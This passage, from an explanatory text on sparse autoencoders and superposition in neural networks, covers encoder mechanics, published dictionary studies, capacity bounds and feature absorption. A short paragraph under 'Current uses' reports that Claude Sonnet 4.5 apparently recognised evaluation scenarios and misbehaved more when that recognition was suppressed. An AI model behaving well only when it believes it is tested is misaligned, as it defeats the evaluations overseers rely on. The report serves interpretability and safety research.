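The three arrows, 120 degrees apart, can serve as a dictionary with d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (-0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (-0.5, -0.87). Suppose the encoder uses the same three vectors, each with a bias of -0.1, the constant c is zero, and λ is 0.2.

The activation vector h = (2, 0) contains the first feature at strength 2. Its dot products with the arrows are 2, -1 and -1. The bias lowers them to 1.9, -1.1 and -1.1, and the ReLU leaves 1.9, 0 and 0. The decoder multiplies d₁ by 1.9 and returns (1.9, 0). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, so the loss is 0.39. The encoder has turned two numbers into three, and only the one for the feature that was present is nonzero.

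The penalty is needed to single out this answer. The three arrows add up to zero, so raising all three activities by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. Activities of 2, 0 and 0 rebuild h perfectly, and so do 3, 1 and 1, but the first list has the lower penalty, 0.4 instead of 1.0.

The encoder is less accurate when two features are active. If the first two both have strength 1, then h = (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and -1. After the bias and the ReLU, the activities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The right latents are active, but at less than half their true strength. No choice of encoder weights would fix this for every combination of features, since a single weighted sum can be the same for a weak feature as for a strong one that another feature partly cancels. A classic optimization method could do better. The problem is milder in a layer with thousands of dimensions,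 where two directions usually overlap far less than these arrows do.

### Shrinkage and dead latents

In the example with one feature, the autoencoder estimates a strength of 1.9 when the true strength is 2. The L1 penalty causes this error, even when training succeeds. If a feature has strength a and the latent has activity f, the loss is (a - f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a - λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates every feature it detects, an effect known as shrinkage. A comment under Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* gives an example with λ = 1, where the loss for a feature of strength 2 is lowest at an activity of 1.5. Features with a strength below λ/2 get an activity of zero, so the autoencoder misses them.

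A TopK autoencoder has no penalty that lowers its activities. With k = 1 and no bias, it would give exactly 2 in the example. But it uses the same number of latents for every input, however many features are present.

Dead latents, which no input activates, are a problem for both kinds. A dead latent's ReLU always outputs zero, and small changes to its encoder weights don't affect the loss, so training can't revive it. It takes up memory and computation but contributes nothing. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

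### A test on known features

A sparse autoencoder can have a low loss without finding the right directions, so testing whether it finds them requires data for which the directions are known. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran this test in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and generated artificial activation vectors by combining about five directions at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together, which made the data more realistic than the basic toy model's.

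For each true direction, the researchers measured the cosine similarity to the most similar dictionary vector, then averaged over all the true directions. The average was close to 1 across a range of penalties, the largest about ten times the smallest, and with dictionaries from the correct size to eight times as large. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the network might learn directions that reconstructed the data well but had little to do with the ones that generated it. That did happen when the penalty was too weak.

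They then tried a language model with six layers and 31 million parameters. Its true features were unknown, so they looked for the signs that had indicated the right dictionary size on the artificial data, such as dead latents, which had appeared once the dictionary was larger than the number of features. The language model did not show these signs. Even the largest dictionary had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes contained rather different directions. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. He also regretted publishing a very tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in a model of width 256, because readers had taken it too seriously.

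So the method can recover features from superposition if the data are sparse sums of fixed directions. The experiment could not show that a language model's activations have this structure.

### Pythia and a one-layer transformer

Two groups got much clearer results from language models in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a project that Sharkey supervised, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Training an autoencoder took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

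Cunningham and colleagues measured interpretability with the automated scoring procedure that OpenAI had applied to the neurons of GPT-2. The main comparison used 150 latents from each layer, taken from dictionaries with twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, or the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth and had nearly vanished by the last layer. They suggest that sparse autoencoders may work less well there, but also that later features may be harder to explain from the input text because they mainly affect the output.

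The latents scored higher than the alternatives, but some of their scores were still low. For the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, the correlations between predicted and actual activity were 0.33, -0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The explanation that scored 0.55 was "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and the one that scored -0.11 was "actions performed by a subject or object".

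The reconstructions also lost a good deal of information. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's version, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means that predicting the next word is roughly as uncertain as choosing among 25 equally likely words. In the layers that contain neurons, many latents died. A dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons could end up with fewer than half of them active enough to analyse, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons.

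They also found that dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions had interpretability scores about as high as those of larger dictionaries, although the smaller ones reconstructed the activations less accurately. So interpretable latents alone are not evidence of superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

Bricken and colleagues used a far smaller model and far more data. Their transformer had a single layer with 512 neurons, and they trained autoencoders on eight billion of its activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. They concentrated on one with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were dead and 292 were active on fewer than one in a million word fragments, which leaves 3,636, or about seven per neuron.

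Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one examines only the text that activates them most, so he saw examples from the whole range of activity. He scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, while a 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis about the unit. Latents also did better than neurons on an automated test, though by a smaller margin. Given an explanation of a unit, a language model had to judge whether the unit made a particular word fragment more likely to come next. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50.

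To measure fidelity, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with its reconstruction and, separately, with zeros, then compared how much each worsened the model's predictions. The reconstruction did 21 percent as much damage as the zeros, so the 4,096 latents preserve 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the predictions. The dictionary with 131,072 latents, trained with a weak penalty, preserved 94.5 percent. They warn that capturing the rest may take disproportionately many latents, since it probably depends on a long tail of rare features.

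### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

These models were tiny by commercial standards, and nobody knew whether the method would work on large ones. In 2024, two companies tried it.

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on residual stream activations from about five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They initialized each latent's encoder vector parallel to its dictionary vector and added a loss term that trains dead latents. As a result, only 7 percent of the latents were dead. Their measures of latent quality generally improved as the dictionaries grew.

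To measure the reconstruction's fidelity, they substituted it for the original activations. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Once a language model is good, reducing its loss even slightly takes much more computing power, so a reconstruction can preserve most of a layer's contribution and still discard much of what made the model better than its predecessors.

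Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because this took less computation than analysing the neurons and partly because they expected abstract features there. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average word fragment, which in the largest dictionary is less than one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

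They also addressed Elhage and colleagues' concern about how much computing power would be needed. By training many smaller autoencoders, they found that the loss fell predictably as they used more computing power, and that the best number of latents rose with it. They could then decide how to divide a given amount of computing power between a larger dictionary and longer training, but they still could not determine how many features the model has. Dead latents became more common with size, rising from 2 percent in the smallest dictionary to 35 percent in the next and 65 percent in the largest, where only about 12 million latents were in use. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's width, so nobody outside the company can calculate the number of latents per dimension.

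Many of the latents were more abstract than those from small models. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it, even though the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Others respond to errors in code or to sarcasm. The researchers checked a few latents by having Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the passages that activated each one fitted its description. They chose latents that were easy to interpret, but in a separate automated comparison, latents picked at random also scored better than the model's neurons.

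One weakness of scores of this kind is that they are broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). It is also unclear whether the dictionaries are complete and whether a larger dictionary splits one latent into several. Still, the large-model studies establish that a model's size does not prevent researchers from obtaining millions of latents, many of which people can describe.

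### Missing curve detectors

In 2024, Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network in which Olah and colleagues had described polysemantic neurons. Olah's group had found a family of curve-detecting neurons there, but none for some orientations. Gorton found latents that detect curves at orientations missing from the neurons. She also found that some polysemantic neurons in these layers split into more interpretable latents.

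The curve detectors are an unusually good test because researchers can predict which features should be there. If a network detects curves at most angles, it would be odd for the angles in between to be missing. A researcher who finds a latent for sarcasm in a language model has no comparable reason to say that it was missing before. But the result concerns simple features in early layers, and the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is much deeper in the network.

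### Ablation and steering

The text or images that activate a latent show what it responds to, but not whether the model uses it. An autoencoder learns from activations, which reflect patterns in the data as well as the model's own processing, so a latent might describe a real pattern that the rest of the model doesn't use. To find out, researchers change the latent's activity and observe what happens to the output. They can set the activity to zero, which is called ablation, or to a chosen value, usually a high one, which is called steering.

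Bricken and colleagues examine in detail a latent that responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up only 0.13 percent of the training data, but 81 percent of the word fragments on which the latent is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, and the neuron whose activity is most similar responds to a mixture of languages other than English, of which Arabic script is a small part.

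To ablate the latent, the researchers ran the model on a passage up to the layer with the neurons and used the encoder to compute the latent's activity. They then subtracted the latent's contribution from the neurons' activity and let the model continue. This left the rest of the neurons' activity in place, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The model became worse at predicting text in Arabic script. The only word fragments that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. To steer the model, the researchers gave it the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue predictably, and held the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model then produced text in Arabic script instead.

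The match between a latent's effect on predictions and the text that activates it is strong evidence that the model uses the latent. The autoencoder had no access to the model's output during training, so it could not have learned the direction for its effect on predictions. Ablation is more informative than steering about how the model normally operates, because it removes something that was present. Steering shows mainly what the direction can do, since holding a latent at its maximum puts the model in a state it may never reach on its own. When Templeton and colleagues set the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to be the bridge.

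Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic latent because its context is easy to define, so it isn't typical. Cunningham and colleagues used a test that doesn't depend on picking a good latent by hand. A model that reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the latents, and copied their values a few at a time into a run on the original sentence. They then measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa version. Copying latents got equally close with fewer and smaller changes than copying the directions found by principal component analysis. Autoencoders trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage comes from sparsity. But the sparser autoencoders could not bring the predictions as close to those for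 the Vanessa version, however many latents the researchers copied, because their reconstructions leave out more.

The same group also used ablation to trace how latents in different layers depend on one another. For a last-layer latent that predicts a closing parenthesis, they removed the previous layer's latents one at a time and recorded which removals most reduced its activity. Repeating this for earlier layers gives a tree of causes.

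### Current uses

The basic method has changed little. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an encoder and a decoder trained on the activations of a frozen model, with a penalty or constraint that keeps most latents at zero. Researchers still interpret a latent by collecting the inputs that activate it most or by intervening along its dictionary vector.

The number of dictionaries has grown. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The company called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. Outside researchers can download the dictionaries instead of paying to train their own.

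Developers also use latents to examine models before release. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers looked for latents whose activity on behavioural tests had increased over training. Several related to fake or suspicious scenarios, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests. The researchers used steering to check whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When they suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

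Sparse autoencoders have done less well at finding concepts that researchers can already specify. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes, trained on labelled examples, detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoder latents did. The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it later produced Gemma Scope 2. If researchers can name a concept and collect examples of it, a probe is simpler and usually more accurate. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for cases where nobody yet knows which concepts to look for, which was also the original problem with polysemantic neurons.

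## Do large models represent more features than they have dimensions?

The evidence that large models represent more features than they have dimensions is indirect, because nobody has a complete list of a large model's features. Researchers have looked at how small groups of neurons respond to particular phrases, tested whether activation vectors are sums of a few directions, and calculated how many features a layer of a given width could hold.

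Any number of directions fit into a plane, so the question is whether the features can still be told apart. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a definition that requires the feature directions to overlap and a single decoder to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The kind of decoder makes a large difference. Suppose two on/off features, each active 1 percent of the time, are stored in opposite directions. A decoder with a ReLU recovers 99 percent of each feature's variance. The best purely linear decoder recovers 50 percent, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

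### Compound words in Pythia

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To find out which neurons carry a feature and how many a probe needs, they trained sparse linear probes, which use at most k neurons in a layer, whereas ordinary linear probes use all of them. They labelled text for more than 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages, and varied k from 256 down to 1. To choose the neurons, they started with those whose average activity differed most between text with and without the feature. They then retrained the probe repeatedly, each time dropping the neurons with the smallest weights. For small k, they also used an optimization method that provably finds the best subset.

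The most relevant cases are 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their parts. The model receives the two words separately and has to detect that they form a compound. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either word when it is paired with a different one. In the early layers, many individual neurons did this almost perfectly.

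This looked like one neuron per phrase until the researchers recorded the same neurons on a much wider range of text and found that each responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of ten billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), 16 of the 20 passages that activated this neuron most strongly contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who examined only those passages would have taken it for a detector of German words.

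A model could still recognise "social security" from the combined activity of three neurons in one layer. Each is more active on this phrase than on phrases containing only one of the two words, but each also responds to other text, sometimes more strongly. Such text rarely activates all three strongly, so the sum of their activities separates "social security" almost perfectly from the rest of the text the researchers observed. The toy model similarly assigned its rarest features to pairs of neurons. A layer of Pythia-70M has about 2,000 neurons, which form more than a billion different groups of three, so such codes have room for many features.

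Phrases are also unusually well suited to superposition. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given position in a text, so two of these features are never active together. The only remaining interference is false readings of absent features, which a nonlinearity can remove.

The weights provide separate evidence. In the toy model, large input weights combined with large negative biases suppress small false readings. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this combination and found it mainly in the early layers of all seven models. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of the layers with neurons use substantially more superposition than the rest.

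In the middle layers, by contrast, they found neurons that seem to respond to a single property of the surrounding text, such as being in French or being written in the programming language Go. Setting one such neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8 percent and hardly affected other text. The toy model also gives important features their own neurons, while less important features share neurons. But the researchers could not rule out that the middle-layer neurons also respond to something very rare.

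### Other readings of the probe results

The features might merely be rotated away from the neurons. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 most predictive neurons with the 50 most predictive coordinates after a random change of axes. The neurons predicted the compound words better, so the axes are not arbitrary. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a different concern, that a neuron may appear to respond to several concepts when the inputs merely share a word, such as "bank" in texts about finance and rivers. This could inflate counts of polysemantic neurons, but it does not explain a neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

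Composition is harder to rule out. If a probe needs three neurons to detect living female soccer players, the feature might be in superposition, or the three neurons might separately represent being alive, being female and playing soccer. This objection applies less to the compound words because their neurons respond to so many unrelated things.

A probe also can't show that training created the feature it detects. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a suitable layer with random weights already makes every "A and B" combination of its inputs readable. "Social security" is such a combination, because the previous word is "social" and the current one is "security". Comparing neurons with random axes doesn't address this, because an untrained layer also applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. The unusual weights in early layers are better evidence that training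 produced the code, though they don't show that the model uses any particular phrase.

Above all, nobody counted the features, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They point to the enormous number of meaningful phrases in text. Like Elhage and colleagues, they also point to the people a model has information about, who probably outnumber even GPT-3's roughly five million neurons. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that each person is a separate feature. A model could instead represent many people by combining features they share, such as first names, surnames and occupations.

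### Are activation vectors sparse sums?

Superposition is useful only if features are rarely active together, so another test is whether activation vectors are sums of a few directions. Deng and colleagues ran this test without judging whether the directions were interpretable. They used sparse coding to fit a dictionary to the activations of one layer, then measured how many dictionary vectors it took to reconstruct each activation vector.

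Simply counting the nonzero coefficients works badly, because a tiny coefficient counts as much as a large one. On artificial data, this count overestimated the true number of active features. A better measure, the average coefficient norm, divides the sum of the coefficients by the largest one. Coefficients of 2, 2 and 2 give 3, while 2, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.1. The measure they relied on most, the normalized loss, also penalises whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct:

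(|h - ĥ|² + λΣᵢfᵢ) / (λ maxᵢfᵢ)

The numerator is the same as the sparse autoencoder's loss, where the fᵢ are the coefficients. In practice, the loss and the largest coefficient were each averaged over many vectors before the division. If the reconstruction is perfect, the two measures agree.

On artificial data, both measures tracked the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also clearly distinguished between three datasets built from sparse sums and three that were not.

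The researchers then analysed the token embeddings of several small language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. All of them had a much lower normalized loss than random vectors from a Gaussian distribution. Wider embeddings had more active features per token, but this number grew more slowly than the width. In four BERT models, every layer was sparse by this measure. Sparsity was highest in the embedding layer, fell in the layers after it, and rose again in the last layers. The researchers suggest that a model detects more and more features as it processes a text, then keeps only those it needs for its prediction.

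These results support the toy model's assumption that features are sparse more than its conclusion that layers represent more features than they have dimensions. A layer with 500 dimensions and 500 features at right angles, five of them active at a time, would also be sparse by this measure. Nor does the number of active features determine what fraction is active, since the five could come from a list of 500 or of 500,000. The measures may also fail in the most important case, when features far outnumber dimensions, because even sparse sums then begin to look Gaussian. So although a low normalized loss is evidence for sparse sums, a high one would not be good evidence against superposition.

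### How many features fit into a layer?

Using a sparse autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues obtained roughly seven latents per neuron. A dictionary this large shows that one can describe the activations as sparse sums of more vectors than the layer has dimensions. But the number of latents may not equal the number of features, because training uses additional latents whenever they improve the reconstruction, whether or not each one is a separate feature. To count features, one would also have to show that the latents correspond to distinct features that can be read separately.

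In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove bounds on how many features could fit in a given width. They consider n features in m dimensions, with at most k active at once and strengths between -1 and 1. Each feature has one direction for storage and one for reading, and every reading must be within ε of the true value for every possible combination of active features. They prove that a width of order k² log n is enough if ε is fixed, and that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) when k is small compared with n. At a given k, the number of features can thus grow exponentially with the width, but allowing more features to be active at once requires a width that grows roughly as k².

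The proof that so many features fit uses random directions, whose entries are all 1/√m or -1/√m. If every pair of directions has a dot product smaller than ε/k in size, then k active features can change a reading by less than k × ε/k = ε. The probability that two random directions overlap by more than this is at most 2exp(-mε²/2k²). There are about n²/2 pairs, so some choice of directions must work whenever

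n < exp(mε²/4k²)

A width of 4,096 is realistic for a language model with several billion parameters, and an ε of 0.5 is just small enough to tell whether an on/off feature is present. With these values, the formula guarantees the following numbers of features.

| Features active at once (k) | Features guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 2 trillion |
| 4 | about 8.9 million |
| 5 | about 28,000 |
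| 6 | about 1,200 |

With six active features, the guarantee is already worse than giving each feature its own dimension. But 4,096 dimensions may still hold more features, because a better arrangement may exist and the requirement is very strict. It covers even the worst combination of active features, in which all the interference adds up, whereas much of it cancels in a typical combination. With random directions and 20 active features of strength 1, interference behaves roughly like noise with a standard deviation of √(20/4,096), or about 0.07. A false reading of 0.5 would then be about seven standard deviations from zero, so even millions of features would cause almost no false alarms.

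Templeton and colleagues reported an upper limit close to 300 active latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. With 300 active features, the standard deviation rises to 0.27, and about 3 percent of inactive features would read above 0.5. Among a million features, that would produce about 32,000 false positives, about a hundred times the number of active features. This estimate is rough, because real features differ in strength and needn't have random directions. But it shows that the number of features a layer can use depends heavily on how many are active at once.

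A width of order k log(n/k) is enough if the decoder can search for the sparsest list of features that explains the activation vector, but the next layer of a network can't run such a search. Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies when the task is to classify on/off features with a weighted sum and a threshold. Adding a bias and an activation function therefore doesn't greatly increase the number of features a layer can represent in this worst-case setting.

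Their proofs also allow more varied geometry than the toy model, which uses the same direction to store and read a feature. With separate directions, "cat" and "happy" can have similar storage directions without interfering, as long as the direction for reading "cat" is at right angles to the one for storing "happy". All these bounds describe what is possible, so finding out whether training uses the available room requires studying actual models.

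### Polysemantic neurons by chance

Polysemantic neurons might also arise in a layer with enough neurons for every feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and presents it as a complement to the usual explanation.

One study used a network much like the toy model, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the neurons' activity. At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to all neurons. The pressure to reconstruct the feature strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

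Two features will sometimes pick the same neuron. With m neurons, the probability of this is 1/m for any given pair. If both features push the neuron's activity in the same direction, they interfere, and the stronger one drives the other away. If they push it in opposite directions, the ReLU at the output removes the false readings. Nothing then separates the two features, and the neuron remains polysemantic. Each pair thus has a probability of about 1/(2m) of ending up together. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

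n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues found numbers close to the formula's in experiments between these sizes. Even a layer with sixteen times as many neurons as features could therefore have a few polysemantic ones.

The features that share a neuron form an antipodal pair, meaning that their directions are opposite. The same arrangement appears in the toy model when it has too few dimensions for its features. So even finding two features with opposite directions would not show that a layer has too few dimensions.

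It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The experiments activated only one feature at a time, so two features sharing a neuron never caused errors by being active together. Training would favor separating features that often occur together. The mechanism also needs something to concentrate each feature in one neuron. In these experiments the penalty did this, but ordinary language model training does not include it, although Shi and colleagues note that noise can have a similar effect.

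The early layers of Pythia also don't fit this version of the explanation well. In the model studied by Lecomte and colleagues, a neuron can keep at most two features, one for each sign, whereas Pythia's neurons respond positively to many unrelated phrases. This doesn't rule out other kinds of accident in training. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from lack of room, from chance or from rotated features.

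Finding more separately readable features in a layer than it has neurons would be the clearest evidence that features share neurons for lack of room rather than by chance, since incidental polysemanticity can't explain such a surplus. In a small network, one could also retrain from starting weights that place features which had shared a neuron on different ones. If they had shared it by chance, they should stay apart without raising the loss. If the layer is short of room, separating them should force other features to share neurons or disappear.

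### Embeddings, neurons and the residual stream

The case for superposition is strongest for embeddings. A language model's vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens, but its embeddings have only hundreds or a few thousand dimensions. If each token's identity counts as a feature, features outnumber dimensions by construction, and the model has to distinguish them. This is also the easiest case for superposition, because only one token is present at each position. But if the features are properties that tokens share, such as the topics Arora and colleagues found in word vectors, their number is again unknown. The sparse sums that Deng and colleagues found in embeddings are compatible with either view.

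There is good evidence that early hidden layers in the Pythia models represent more features than they have neurons. Polysemantic neurons in these layers jointly identify phrases, and their weights have the form expected from the toy model. A shortage of neurons explains these two findings together better than rotation or the version of the chance explanation studied so far. In later layers, the evidence comes more from sparse autoencoders, so it depends more on whether their latents are real features.

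The residual stream has no neurons whose responses could serve as evidence of superposition, but the model's structure gives a reason to expect it there. Pythia-70M has about 12,000 neurons, which all add their output to a residual stream with 512 dimensions. If later layers need separate information from even 5 percent of those neurons (about 600) at the same point, the stream has to carry more features than it has dimensions. But many neurons may carry overlapping information, and later layers can remove what earlier ones wrote. Shi and colleagues also point out that a study linking superposition to how language models improve with width measured only the output layer, where each token has its own vector. Superposition in the residual stream is therefore a well-motivated inference, supported by large dictionaries but not by an independent count of features.

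## Do the extracted features match the fixed list that the toy model assumes?

In the toy model, researchers choose the number of features before training, and each feature has a single direction and is active independently of the others. Sparse autoencoders apply much of this setup to large models. Researchers again choose the number of dictionary entries in advance, and each entry has the same direction in every context. Training produces a dictionary of that size whether or not the model has a fixed list of features.

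The autoencoder method relies on features being independent, although this assumption doesn't appear in its formula. The sparsity penalty favours the dictionary that describes the activations with the least total activity. If features are rare and independent, that dictionary tends to have one entry per feature, since any particular combination hardly ever occurs. But adding an entry for a combination can lower the penalty when two features regularly occur together.

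Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the fixed list would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no entry breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers have tested these properties by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, decomposing latents, and repeating the training from different starting points.

### From one San Francisco latent to eleven

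Bricken and colleagues found that latents divide as dictionaries grow, and called this feature splitting. One of their latents responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco with a dictionary of 1 million latents, two with 4 million and eleven with 34 million.

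Some splitting is compatible with a fixed list. If a dictionary is shorter than the list, one latent may have to represent several related features, which a larger dictionary can separate. If the list is fixed, splitting should stop once the dictionary is as long as the list.

Leask and colleagues give a reason why features may keep splitting as the dictionary grows. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. Only one is needed if the dictionary has nine latents, one for each combination. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and both features have strength 1, their sum has length √2, so the L1 penalty falls from 2 to about 1.4. Enlarging a dictionary makes room for such combinations, so it can lead away from the underlying list of colours and shapes.

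To see what larger dictionaries add, the researchers trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A transferred latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Similarity between dictionary vectors predicted the outcome fairly well. By this criterion, 657 of the latents in the dictionary of 1,536 were new compared with the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". The others resembled existing latents, sometimes several at once, as a latent for blue squares would resemble one for blue and one for squares.

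They also tried to break latents into smaller parts by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 vectors. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five in 73 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts explain only 55 percent of the variance in the dictionary vectors, so "Einstein" may be partly a combination of shared properties and partly a feature of its own.

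### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

A related problem arises when one feature always implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that a sparse autoencoder may then learn a latent that appears to mean "starts with S" but is inactive on "short", a problem they call absorption.

Suppose that "starts with S" has the direction s and "short" has the direction t, at right angles, and that both have length 1. On most S words the activation vector contains s, and on "short" it contains s + t. The natural dictionary has one latent for s and one for t, so "short" activates both, with a total activity of 2. In the absorbing dictionary, the vector of the "short" latent is s + t, and the encoder detects "starts with S" using s - t. On "short", this gives a reading of

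(s - t) · (s + t) = 1 - 1 = 0

The "starts with S" latent is therefore inactive, and the "short" latent rebuilds the whole vector with an activity of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them.

If "short" occurs with probability r and other S words with probability q, the average activity is q + 2r for the natural dictionary and q + r for the absorbing one. In one experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the general feature was active on 25 percent of inputs and the specific one on 5 percent, so q is 0.20 and r is 0.05. The averages are 0.30 for the natural dictionary and 0.25 for the absorbing one. These averages assume that the vector s + t can be longer than the others. If every dictionary vector must have length 1, the absorbing latent needs an activity of √2 and its dictionary's average rises to 0.27, still below 0.30.

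The experiment used four features at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions, and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with a more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one, but still recovered the other two. The data contained no superposition, so overlapping directions can't have caused the absorption.

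The same thing happens in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues used linear probes to find the directions along which the model represents first letters. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3, one latent detects S words fairly well but is inactive on "short". A latent for variants of "short" is active instead. The S direction is only a small part of this latent's vector, about a fifth as large as in the S-word latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the S direction from its vector, ablating it had no significant effect. The model therefore represents and uses the fact that "short" starts with S, but anyone who monitors only the S-word latent will miss this.

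Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. It also occurred in TopK autoencoders, since absorbing a feature lets them use one of their k active latents for something else. The researchers counted a case only if the main latent was completely inactive and a single other latent dominated, so they probably underestimated how often absorption happens.

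Ordinary splitting is much less of a problem than absorption. In another dictionary for the same model, "starts with L" had split into one latent for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. A researcher can find both and add them together. The exceptions that absorption creates are harder to predict, because a researcher can't tell from how a "starts with S" latent responds to other words that it will fail to respond to "short".

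### Nine runs on the same data

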